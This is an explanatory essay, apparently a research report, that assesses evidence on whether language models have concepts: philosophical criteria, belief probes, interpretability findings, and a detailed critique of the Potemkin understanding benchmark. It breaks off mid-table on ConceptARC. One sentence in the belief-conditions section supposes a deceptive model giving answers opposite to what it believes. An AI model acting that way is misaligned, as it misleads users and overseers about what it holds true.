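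*Fodor on Concept Possession*, a post on the philosopher Colin McGinn's website, objects that even Fodor treats a concept as an ability, the ability to think about something. A paralysed person may have legs but be unable to walk, and someone might similarly have a concept that they can't use. That seems possible, but it would mean that even failure in every channel doesn't show that a concept is missing. Anyone claiming that the concept was still there would need evidence from inside the system, just as we can see the legs of a person who can't walk.

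### A place among other concepts

Inferential-role accounts identify a concept by its links to other concepts, as BACHELOR is identified by its links to MAN and UNMARRIED. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that some philosophers think this tradition suits language models especially well. A model trained only on text has little to learn from except how words relate to one another.

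Here one kind of output could be enough in principle, since a tester could map thousands of links with yes/no answers. But a short test would not be enough, because two different concepts can share any small number of links.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a network in models' hidden states. They gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word being described, in this case "moon". LLaMA3-70B, an open-weight model, gave exactly the intended word for 79.5% of descriptions after one worked example and 89.5% after 24.

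The researchers then measured how similar the model's hidden states were for each pair of concepts. If the model has a stable network, the pattern of similarities should stay much the same whichever examples come first. The pattern after one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern after 120, and by 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. The similarities also correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers.

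The match was weaker when people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. LLaMA3-70B's similarities predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% by chance and 43% for FastText. People don't always agree on this task, so no method could reach 100%.

Models whose networks resembled LLaMA3-70B's also did better on a range of language and reasoning tests, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This may be partly because larger models tend to do better at everything. The study gives good evidence that models arrange concepts much as people do, but a model could place a concept correctly and still have trouble applying it. For example, a model might have MOON in the right place between SUN and PLANET but miscount the moons in a story.

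### Recombining concepts

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, under which anyone who has a concept can combine it freely with their other concepts. Many theorists include this condition in their otherwise different accounts of concepts. Shea gives the example of a person with the concepts ANJI, BRYCE and LOVES. If they can think that Anji loves Bryce, they can also think that Bryce loves Anji, and that any other person they have a concept of loves any other.

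A few concepts can combine into many thoughts. Someone with concepts of ten people and five relations, such as loving and fearing, should be able to think 10 × 9 × 5 = 450 thoughts about how one person relates to another. A tester can therefore ask about combinations that are unlikely to be in a model's training data. A model that handles only familiar combinations has probably learned phrases rather than the concepts in them.

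The constraint concerns what someone can think, not what they know. The reversal curse, in which a model can name the film a person directed but not the film's director, therefore doesn't violate it. A better test would state a new combination and have the model use it: "Bryce loves Anji, but Anji doesn't love Bryce. Whose love is unreturned?" Testing one kind of output could cover many such combinations, though a failure might still come from the format of the question.

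It is also unclear how strict the constraint should be. *The generality of particular thought* argues against Evans's strong version and defends a weaker one. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea replies to a commentary on his book and allows that even human concepts might not recombine freely. A model's failure to make a few combinations is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks a concept than the strong version would suggest.

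### Getting it wrong

It must also be possible to misapply a concept. If no use of "partridge" could be a mistake, the word would not be about partridges. There has to be a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on what seems right to whoever is using the word.

Beckmann and Queloz describe two views of where this standard comes from. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge a use to be right or wrong. Others think the standard comes from function. If an internal state has the function of representing partridges, then it is an error when a pheasant triggers it. A state can get its function through selection, and training a network is a kind of selection. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models plausibly meet the condition on either view.

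The type of mistake a system makes helps show whether it has a concept. Someone who takes a pheasant for a partridge probably has the concept of a partridge and has applied it badly, but someone who takes a bicycle for one almost certainly lacks the concept. Multiple choice is a poor way to find out which mistakes a model makes, because the tester chooses the possible mistakes in advance. Free text shows more of them, although a strange answer may also mean that the model misread the instructions.

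### Why psychologists use several tasks

Psychologists often study minds that can't explain what they know. They use several tasks because each requires abilities besides the knowledge being tested. Infants, for example, understand words before they can say them, so a speaking task would miss some of what they know.

Shea says that researchers who ask whether an animal has a concept often want to know whether its responses extend to a whole category. Suppose a pigeon learns to peck at photographs of trees. It might be reacting to green, so a tester would also show it photographs of bare trees and green cars. Other researchers ask whether an animal can learn an abstract relation, such as same and different, which it could not recognise from any single colour or shape.

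When children are told a story about an animal that was born a skunk but came to look and behave like a cat, they reliably say it is still a skunk. If they only had to sort photographs, they couldn't show that they care about more than looks. Similarly, a child could get every problem on an arithmetic worksheet right without understanding that repeated division never reaches zero. Shea cites evidence that this understanding is the key to grasping division.

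Two common tasks for number words show how verdicts on one child can conflict. In Give-a-Number, the tester asks the child for some number of toys from a pile. In Point-to-X, the child sees two pictures and points to the one that shows the number. Imagine a girl who knows what "one" means but has not learned the larger numbers:

| Task | What she does | What it suggests about "four" |
|---|---|---|
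| "Give me four fish" | Hands over a fistful | She doesn't know it |
| "Point to four fish": one fish or four | Points to the four | She knows it |
| "Point to four fish": three fish or four | Guesses | She doesn't know it |

She passes the middle test by elimination. She knows which picture shows one fish and assumes that "four" must mean the other. All three results make sense if she knows that "four" means a number other than one but doesn't know which number.

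Each task has a weakness. Give-a-Number requires the girl to count out objects and stop at the right moment, so she could fail it even if she knew the word. Point-to-X removes that demand, but with only two pictures to choose from, she would guess right half the time. A model that picks an answer by ruling out the other options could similarly be right without having the concept.

Brain injury can produce equally sharp conflicts. Shea describes patients who have lost motor abilities that normally accompany the use of a concept such as HAMMER, but who can still name pictures of objects and say what the objects are for. A tester who only asked them to show how to use a hammer might wrongly conclude that they had lost the concept. These patients are also evidence against the claim that concepts consist entirely of simulated seeing and acting.

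### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that testers should also examine a language model's internal states. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may not be motivated by money. However, researchers can read and alter every number in its hidden states.

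Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief:

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readout is mostly right about settled matters the model should know | It rates "Paris is the capital of France" as true |
| Coherence | The readout respects logic and doesn't change with rewording | It rates "Paris is not in France" as false if it rates "Paris is in France" as true |
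| Uniformity | The same readout works across subjects | It works for cities and for the sizes of numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces text | Pushing "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend a newspaper in the rain |

All four come in degrees, and none is enough alone. Accuracy can mislead because testers have to use settled questions, where the true answers are also easy to check online or accepted by most Westerners, so a system could score well by detecting either of those properties instead of truth. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to one set of common facts, the accuracy of other researchers' probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The probes had found something that matched truth only in sentences without "not".

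Testers can check whether a readout is coherent without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for example, but a coherent readout can't rate both "even" and "odd" as probably true. However, a coherent readout may be tracking something other than truth, because many other properties are coherent too, including what most Westerners believe.

Uniformity helps with both problems, because a readout that works on many subjects is less likely to have picked up a pattern that happens to hold in one dataset. But requiring uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model could track truth in a different way for every subject, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of them.

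Whether a system uses a concept is hard to test because beliefs alone don't determine behaviour. An honest model and a deceptive one could hold the same belief and give opposite answers.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing their hidden states reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on diverse data found directions for truth that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

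Models may become more coherent as they improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models come closer to following the theorem, which specifies how much new evidence should change one's confidence. Updating beliefs coherently goes beyond the original condition, which covers only beliefs held at one time.

It would be unfair to require a system to be fully coherent, since people aren't either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests treating coherence as a reference point and studying departures from it.

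Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that a system has a belief if attributing it predicts the system's actions well enough, so they don't need to find a representation of the belief inside the system. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to models, arguing that if a model acts as if it holds a belief, a single number for the belief's strength should roughly predict the model's answers to different questions. On this view, agreement between different kinds of output is much of what it means to have a belief.

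The four conditions concern beliefs, but they also apply fairly well to concepts. A representation of "renewable" should pick out clear cases, stay consistent under rewording, work for tides as well as firewood, and affect the model's later output.

### Judging understanding by its mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz argue that understanding depends partly on how a system gets its answers. They define understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels. At the first level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. At the second, it connects things into facts, and at the third, it finds a principle that unifies many facts.

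Their main example of the lowest level is a pattern of activity researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge, so it did not represent bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers raised it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

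That reply shows that the pattern affects what the model writes, rather than just accompanying mentions of the bridge. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the pattern never gets that strong on its own. Researchers still debate how reliably the method used to find the pattern identifies the units a model actually uses.

For facts about a changing world, Beckmann and Queloz use the example of Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it still produced legal moves in games that began with an opening left out of its training. Using probes, they could read the contents of all 64 squares from its hidden states. When they altered the represented board, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Near the end of a game, however, it seemed to rely less on this board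 and more on shortcuts.

The example of a principle comes from a small network that learned addition on a loop of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13. At first the network memorised its training sums and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers found that it had begun to treat numbers as angles on a circle. Leaving out some details, it scores each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* like this:

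$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

For *c* = 13, the difference is exactly 113, a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. For *c* = 14, the cosine is 0.998 when *k* = 1, but it would be −0.61 at *k* = 40, for example. This network adds the cosines for five values of *k*, which gives the right answer a clearly higher total than the others.

On the training sums, a model gets the same score whether it memorises or calculates. Testing it on new sums revealed the change without anyone looking inside the model, but could not have revealed the circles. Output tests are less helpful with large models, because testers seldom know which questions are new to the model.

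Large models also combine different methods on the same problem. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on a unifying principle or on many shallow tricks.

Finding a mechanism that works correctly doesn't settle whether a model has a concept, because other mechanisms may override it. Researchers have found components that correctly process the logical form of an argument. Yet models are less likely to accept a valid argument with odd premises, such as "All apples are vegetations", than one of the same form with ordinary premises about fruit. The components that respond to content can outweigh the ones that respond to form. A tester therefore needs to study the model's internals to explain its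 answers, but also needs the answers to see which mechanism prevails.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that models' internal states meet the main philosophical conditions for representing the world, including carrying information about it, affecting behaviour and mirroring the structure of what they represent. But they leave open whether models act consistently enough to have beliefs and desires.

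### Does an unusual pattern of errors show that concepts are missing?

Some researchers think that models fail in ways that count against their having concepts at all. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, describes models' successes and failures as unlike those of any natural intelligence, and suggests that this difference may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept". Xu and colleagues summarise a related argument that models must be relying on associations between words, because they make errors that people don't and react too strongly to small changes in context.

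The argument has some force because we attribute concepts partly to predict behaviour. If a person can explain what makes an energy source renewable, we expect them to know that tidal power is renewable. A keystone set is a few questions that no person could answer correctly without understanding the concept, and it depends on abilities going together in this way. If a model can have one of these abilities without the other, saying that it "has the concept" is much less useful for predicting what it will do next.

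Others reply that this judges models by a human standard. Shea points out that "concept" is a theoretical term that people can define in different ways. A broad definition could require everything that supports conceptual thought in humans, including working memory, control of attention and the ability to simulate scenes. A narrow one could require only general-purpose recombination, which young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals would meet. Current models may lack much of what the broad definition includes, and Shea considers this a deep difference from human thinking. But he doesn't think it necessarily means they have no concepts.

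The reply works better when a model's answers are stable but unlike ours than when they are unstable. The patients who could no longer use a hammer show that a person can lose part of the usual human pattern and keep the concept, so a model's inability to simulate movement is weak evidence that it lacks the concept. But if a model's verdict on tides changes whenever someone rewords the question, that is strong evidence against the concept, because it violates coherence, which Herrmann and Levinstein require without assuming that the system resembles a person.

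Evidence of this kind can narrow the dispute without ending it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) traces such disagreements to older ones about the nature of language and cognition, and Goldstein and Levinstein mention that there may be no definite fact about how our existing concepts of the mind apply to models. Shea advises stating which abilities one means by "concept" and what those abilities explain. A tester could then report that a model sorts energy sources correctly and draws the right inferences about them, but fails with unfamiliar combinations. People who disagree about whether the model has the concept could still agree on what it can do.

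## Why might an exam that certifies a person fail to certify a model?

An exam asks only a few of the possible questions about a subject, yet people take a good mark as evidence that a student understands the rest of it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this inference works for students because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. A model that misunderstands them in other ways could pass the same exam without understanding the concepts it covers. The argument is hard to fault, but the experiments show less about how often this happens than their headline figures suggest.

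### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a set of rules for describing things. The rules for a haiku sort poems into haikus and other poems. "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" doesn't sort anything, so it is a fact, not a concept.

Let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that labels each string in *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. The set *F*<sub>h</sub> contains every interpretation that a person might have, so each member other than *f*\* is a way for people to misunderstand the concept.

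Nobody can check a student's verdict on every string. A keystone set *S* is a small group of strings, with none to spare, that rules out every human misunderstanding:

$$\text{if } f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

Suppose a man thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. Every haiku he writes will be wrong in the same way. To keep the example small, suppose also that the only other mistake people can make is thinking that any three-line poem is a haiku. The table shows how the man, a person who makes the other mistake, and an imaginary model would judge five strings.

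| String | Correct | "5-8-5" | "Any three lines" | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A 5-7-5 poem about frost | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A 5-7-5 poem about rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A 5-8-5 poem | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A 6-7-5 poem | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The definition and the 5-8-5 poem are each a keystone set on their own, because both mistaken people get them wrong. The frost poem is not, because someone who accepts any three lines as a haiku gets it right by luck.

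The model gets the definition and the 5-8-5 poem right, and a person who gave the same answers would understand haikus. But the model rejects the rain poem and accepts the 6-7-5 poem. No rule about syllables could produce these errors, since the model accepts one 5-7-5 poem and rejects another. Mancoridis and colleagues call each string that the model gets wrong a potemkin, and say that such a model has potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress visitors.

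Let *F*<sub>l</sub> be the set of interpretations that any possible language model could have. The main result is that keystone sets are valid tests for models if *F*<sub>l</sub> = *F*<sub>h</sub>, meaning that models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. This condition is stronger than necessary, because the tests are also valid if models can make only some of the mistakes people can, and no others.

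Even the weaker condition fails if it must hold for "any possible model", because someone could train a model to give the right exam answers and nonsense everywhere else. So the interesting question is how common potemkins are in the models people use, and only experiments can answer it.

An exam score still has some value if the condition fails. As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. But we can no longer conclude from the score that the model can do the other things a person with that score could do.

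### Defining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by testing seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models were Llama-3.3, Claude-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current models.

The keystone for each concept was a definition. The researchers graded the definitions themselves and found 94.2% of them correct. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, they looked at how well it used the concept in three tasks:

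| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme, in which the sounds are similar but not identical | 0.55 | About 27.5% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strategy that is best whatever the other player does | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when it then had to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they don't.

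The classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers. A coin flip gets half of these questions right, so doubling puts pure guessing at 1 and perfect answers at 0. Subtracting the rate from 1 gives the usual score corrected for chance, so a rate of 0.55 is the same as a corrected score of 0.45. This could mean that the models knew the answer 45% of the time and guessed the other 55%, getting half of those guesses wrong.

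*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the doubling for making the numbers look bigger. The doubling does make the table easy to misread, because classification has the highest potemkin rate although the models made the fewest mistakes on it. But the post is wrong to halve all three rates. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rate, so the models did get 40% of the other two tasks wrong. The conference version of their paper adds to the confusion by giving 0.44 as the overall classification rate, although the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.

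Doubling is right if half of the examples are valid, as they were for the literary techniques and game theory, which had five valid and five invalid examples per concept. For the biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists decided which posts showed which bias. This method doesn't ensure that half of the labels are positive, so a model that knew nothing but always gave the more common answer could get a rate well below 1.

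Requiring models to define the concept correctly first also barely changed the results. Only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, so the potemkin rate is nearly the same as the plain error rate on each task. A question that almost every model gets right does little to distinguish models that understand a concept from models that don't. The experiment is good evidence that these models were better at defining concepts than at using them, but there were too few wrong definitions to show whether models that defined a concept correctly were more likely to use it correctly.

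### Rates that depend on the subject and the task

The averages hide large differences. This table gives the lowest and highest share of wrong answers among the seven models, with the doubling removed from the first column:

| | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 20% to 33% | 17% to 67% | 25% to 58% |
| Game theory | 9% to 27% | 22% to 100% | 31% to 51% |
| Psychological biases | 31% to 41% | 0% to 27% | 0% to 64% |

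The models were worst at recognising psychological biases but did well at inventing examples of them. In game theory it was the other way round. Gemini-2.0 misjudged only 18% of other people's examples, but none of the games it invented were right.

That 100% failure rate rests on nine games at most, because each model generated one example per concept. The games could also be hard to build. For Pareto optimality, the model had to invent a table of payoffs with three choices for each player and exactly the specified number of outcomes that neither player could improve on without hurting the other. The instructions could require all 18 payoffs to be different. Someone could understand Pareto optimality well and still get this wrong on the first try.

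Literary tasks also had extra requirements. A model might have to write an example about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity", or one without any adjectives. Counting syllables and finding rhymes are also awkward for a system that receives text as tokens rather than sound, though only four of the 12 literary concepts depend on sound. The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

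The classification task requires a yes/no answer, so a model that outputs Yes for almost everything, like the smallest one Villuri and colleagues tested, would get a high potemkin rate for any concept. Logit margins could show how much of the 27.5% comes from misplaced thresholds, at least for the open-weight models.

### Letting a model mark its own work

A model that gets examples wrong might have a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, like the man with his 5-8-5 haikus, or it might have no consistent idea. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five valid and five invalid examples of each concept. They then showed each example to the model that wrote it, in a separate conversation, and asked whether it was valid.

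The incoherence score is twice the share of disagreements, so the average score of 0.22 means the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude-3.5 scored 0.61, and on game theory Claude-3.5 did no better than chance. But the other seven models scored 0.19 or less, and o3-mini scored only 0.03.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins reflect incoherence as well as mistaken ideas. This conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 much better than the other models. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on only 2% of its own examples but misclassified nearly 24% of the examples people had collected. That looks more like a stable but incorrect interpretation. It could also mean that models write textbook examples that are easy to recognise, in which case a low incoherence score doesn't show much.

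The researchers then built an automatic test that needs no experts:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark.
2. If it is right, it writes five more questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each new question, and then writes a second version of the answer with a subtle error.
4. The same model marks both versions without being told where they came from.

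The test counts a potemkin whenever the model marks its own answer as incorrect or its deliberately flawed answer as correct. In one example, a Claude model correctly stated that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. It wrongly marked this answer as incorrect. The two people share great-great-grandparents, so they are third cousins.

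The average rate was 0.62. This rate is again doubled, so about 31% of the marks were incorrect. The rates ranged from 0.36 for Claude-3.5 to 0.86 for Gemini-2.0.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true rate. Their reasoning is easiest to see for the answers that the model meant to be correct:

| Answer | Model's mark | Does the test count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | No, and nothing went wrong |
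| Right | Incorrect | Yes, because the model misjudged |
| Wrong | Incorrect | Yes, because the model answered wrongly |
| Wrong | Correct | No, although it got both steps wrong |

Every mark the test counts involves a mistake somewhere, and the last row shows mistakes it misses, so the true share of mistakes can't be lower than the share the test finds. This supports the 31% figure, but doubling it to 62% requires the further assumption that a model guesses whenever it doesn't know.

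These mistakes also may not all be misunderstandings. The judge was supposed to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, so it could reject a right answer over a clumsy explanation. For the flawed versions, the model had to add a subtle error. If the error was so slight that the answer remained true, the judge would be right to accept it, but the test would count that as a potemkin. People also often miss small errors in their own writing even when they understand the subject.

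The procedure also starts from weak evidence. A model that knows nothing gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, and nobody would say that one such answer proves that a person understands a concept. The 31% figure is therefore a reasonable lower bound on how often these models made an error somewhere in the process, but not on how often they passed a real keystone set and then failed.

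### Can people define concepts that they can't use?

The experiment assumes that a person who can define a concept understands it. The LessWrong post calls this obviously wrong, because students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams.

Research on mathematics teaching supports the objection. *Concept image and concept definition in mathematics* introduced a distinction between a concept's formal definition and a person's concept image, which is everything they associate with the concept. The image may contradict itself or the definition. For example, a student might say that a function gives exactly one output for each input, but refuse to call *y* = 4 a function because nothing in it varies.

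*Different views* (2010) cites several studies in which the definitions of "function" that students gave differed considerably from the images they used. Students can also hold contradictory ideas about a concept without noticing, because they use the ideas in different contexts. *Surprises from mathematics education research* adds that students don't switch to the formal definition as readily as a mathematician would.

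So the claim that no person would answer like these models is too strong, at least for formal mathematics. A haiku is much simpler than a function, and it is hard to imagine someone who can state the 5-7-5 rule and count syllables but not recognise a haiku. It is easier to imagine someone memorising that accismus means pretending to refuse something you want, and then failing to spot it in a poem.

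Mancoridis and colleagues accept part of this. They say that real keystone sets may need several questions, and that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we see them apply it a few times. The proceedings version of the paper describes a person who understands haikus as someone who can define one "and provide a few examples", but the benchmark asked only for the definition.

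The general argument holds despite this objection, because it requires only that some set of questions is a keystone for people. The objection is a more serious problem for the measured rates. If a definition is not a keystone for some concept, then defining the concept correctly but misusing it is an ordinary human failure, and a model that does the same has not shown a potemkin.

### Would people do better on the same tasks?

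An obvious check would be to give people the same test. Testers could ask a group to define the 32 concepts, then have those who define each one correctly do the same three tasks. The case for potemkins would be strong if these people got 5% wrong where the models got 40%, but much weaker if they got 30% wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues did not do this. They addressed the worry that people might also fail the tasks by giving examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. In one, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but then failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have been correct.

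The researchers picked these examples because they were convincing. They show that models sometimes make mistakes that people wouldn't, but not that most of the mistakes in the 27.5% or 40% were of this kind. The lay summary of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the tasks as simpler tasks that anyone with real understanding would handle easily. That is fair for the triangle, but not for a payoff table with 18 different numbers.

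The labelling of the psychological biases gives some indication of how people would do. Three psychologists judged each post, and the majority decided the label. Whenever they split two to one, the dissenting psychologist's judgement would have counted as an error. The models made their most frequent classification errors on these posts, so part of that error rate may reflect disagreement about what counts as, for example, catastrophising in a complaint about a boyfriend.

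The LessWrong author also wanted a human baseline, but guessed that people's error rate would probably be lower than 20% to 30%. That seems plausible for the simpler concepts, though nobody has measured it.

### How many slips can understanding survive?

Under the formal definition, a model has potemkin understanding if it passes the keystone set but misjudges even one string out of millions, because its interpretation then differs from *f*\*.

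By the same standard, a poet who miscounts the syllables in one haiku would not understand haikus. The framework avoids this result for people by letting *F*<sub>h</sub> contain only real misunderstandings, as if people never made careless mistakes. It makes no similar allowance for models. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, it compares human competence with model performance, which is unfair to the models.

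The exam also assumes that the model has an interpretation to examine. An interpretation, treated as a function, gives each string one verdict, but a model that samples its answers may accept a poem now and reject it a minute later. GPT-4o was so incoherent on game theory that it may be more accurate to say it had no settled interpretation than to say it had a wrong one.

Repeating the questions would help to separate slips from misunderstandings. Suppose a model answers a question about a certain poem correctly 80% of the time. The majority of five answers will then be right about 94% of the time, so most of its errors disappear. If the model misunderstands something about the poem and is usually wrong, the majority will usually be wrong too.

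Some of the reported error rates are too high to dismiss as slips, since we would not call a person who misjudges four in ten examples merely careless. But there is no agreed error rate that indicates misunderstanding. Keyon Vafa, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (*Does AI understand?*, 2025) that there was "definitely no consensus" about what it would mean for something to understand.

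### Would a longer exam work?

If one definition is too little evidence, a tester could ask more questions. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated this by adding up to four classification questions to the keystone. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then got ten further questions right, and they excluded models that did no better than chance.

Models met this standard 19% of the time when the keystone was only the definition. Mancoridis and colleagues report that the figure rose to 40% when models also had to answer four classification questions correctly. They call the improvement modest and take it as evidence that larger keystone sets don't solve the problem.

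The same numbers can also be read more hopefully. Ten right answers in a row is a hard standard. A model with a 91% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would meet it only about 39% of the time. If errors were random and equally likely on every concept, the longer keystone would not have helped at all. The figure doubled because models are reliable on some concepts and unreliable on others, and the extra questions help identify which.

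Four yes/no questions are simply not many. Suppose a model has mastered one concept in five and gets 70% of questions right on the rest. It will pass all four questions on about 24% of the concepts it hasn't mastered, since 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. Among the concepts it passes, the share it has mastered is:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7^4} \approx 0.51$$

With ten questions in the keystone, the share would rise to about 0.90. These numbers are invented, but the rise is similar to the one in the simulation. It suggests that a long enough exam could certify a model fairly well for questions of the same type.

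A longer exam of this kind would still not show that the model could do other things with the concept. In the simulation, both the extra questions and the final ten were classification questions. DeepSeek-R1 classified games best of the seven models, getting 9% wrong, but about half of its edits to games were wrong. An examiner can assume that a person who has one of these abilities also has the other, but Mancoridis and colleagues have given good reason to doubt that assumption for models.

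### Other tests and newer models

Mathematics gives some independent support. In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o exercises from an algebra textbook. When it failed one because of a conceptual error, they asked it to describe the concept, and it usually did so correctly and thoroughly. One case involved the Rational Root Theorem, which limits the numerators and denominators of fractions that can solve certain equations. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly, but when a question swapped the numerator and the denominator, it judged the question as if they had not been swapped.

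This check started with failures, so it can't show how often a model that can describe a concept goes on to misuse it. Gao and colleagues also wrote 1,110 quiz questions about the textbook's concepts and counted a question as solved only if a model got it right with the options in four different orders. Qwen2-Math-7B's score fell from 74% to 46%. They see this as evidence of shallow pattern-matching, but a stricter rule lowers any score. If each answer had an independent 74% chance of being right, all four would be right only 30% of the time, so the model was more consistent than independent answers would be.

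Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on 2026 models, and the older results don't show a clear trend to extrapolate. DeepSeek-R1 has the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, with extra training to reason before it answers. R1 was more coherent than V3 and slightly better at classifying, but it got 52% of edits wrong, compared with 36% for V3. Its potemkin rate on the automatic test was also higher, at 0.50 compared with 0.38.

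The closest recent evidence comes from a test of definitions in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026). Ejaz, Peña and Herbold took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing key words. One false version defined a hyperparameter as a variable that sets "the structure", leaving out "of a neural network". They asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whether each definition was correct.

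Most of the models rejected the false definitions but also many true ones, sometimes for invented reasons. Ejaz and colleagues had expected them to accept nearly all of the true definitions and miss many of the false ones. Opus 4.6 leaned toward accepting definitions, and often did so after pointing out problems with them. Reasoning at length did not reliably help.

This suggests that newer models can still be poor judges of definitions, but it may exaggerate the problem. The prompt had a slot for the definition but none for the term, so the models may have had to decide whether a definition was correct without knowing what it was supposed to define. A careful person in that position might also reject many true definitions. The study also didn't have the models apply any of the terms, so it doesn't show whether they can now use the concepts they define.

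## When explanation and use disagree, which one shows what the model knows?

Neither explanation nor use reliably shows what a model knows. Use seemed the stricter test in the potemkin experiments, where models defined concepts well but used them badly. But a model can also reach a right answer by a method unrelated to the concept, or understand the concept but make a mistake applying it. To tell these cases apart, testers need to score the explanation and the answer separately, then check whether the model used the explanation to get the answer.

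### Scoring the rule as well as the grid

ConceptARC is a set of puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The 480 puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, with 30 for each.

Researchers who use puzzles of this kind usually score only the final grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) also asked for the rule in words. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which are all well behind current models. The text version presented each grid as a table of digits, one digit per colour, and the image version used pictures. In both versions, the models had to return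 a rule and a grid of digits, and a grid counted as correct only if every cell was right.

The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three classes. The examples here come from a puzzle in which the top and bottom objects disappear:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Fits the examples and uses the puzzle's concept | Remove the topmost and bottommost regions (Claude) |
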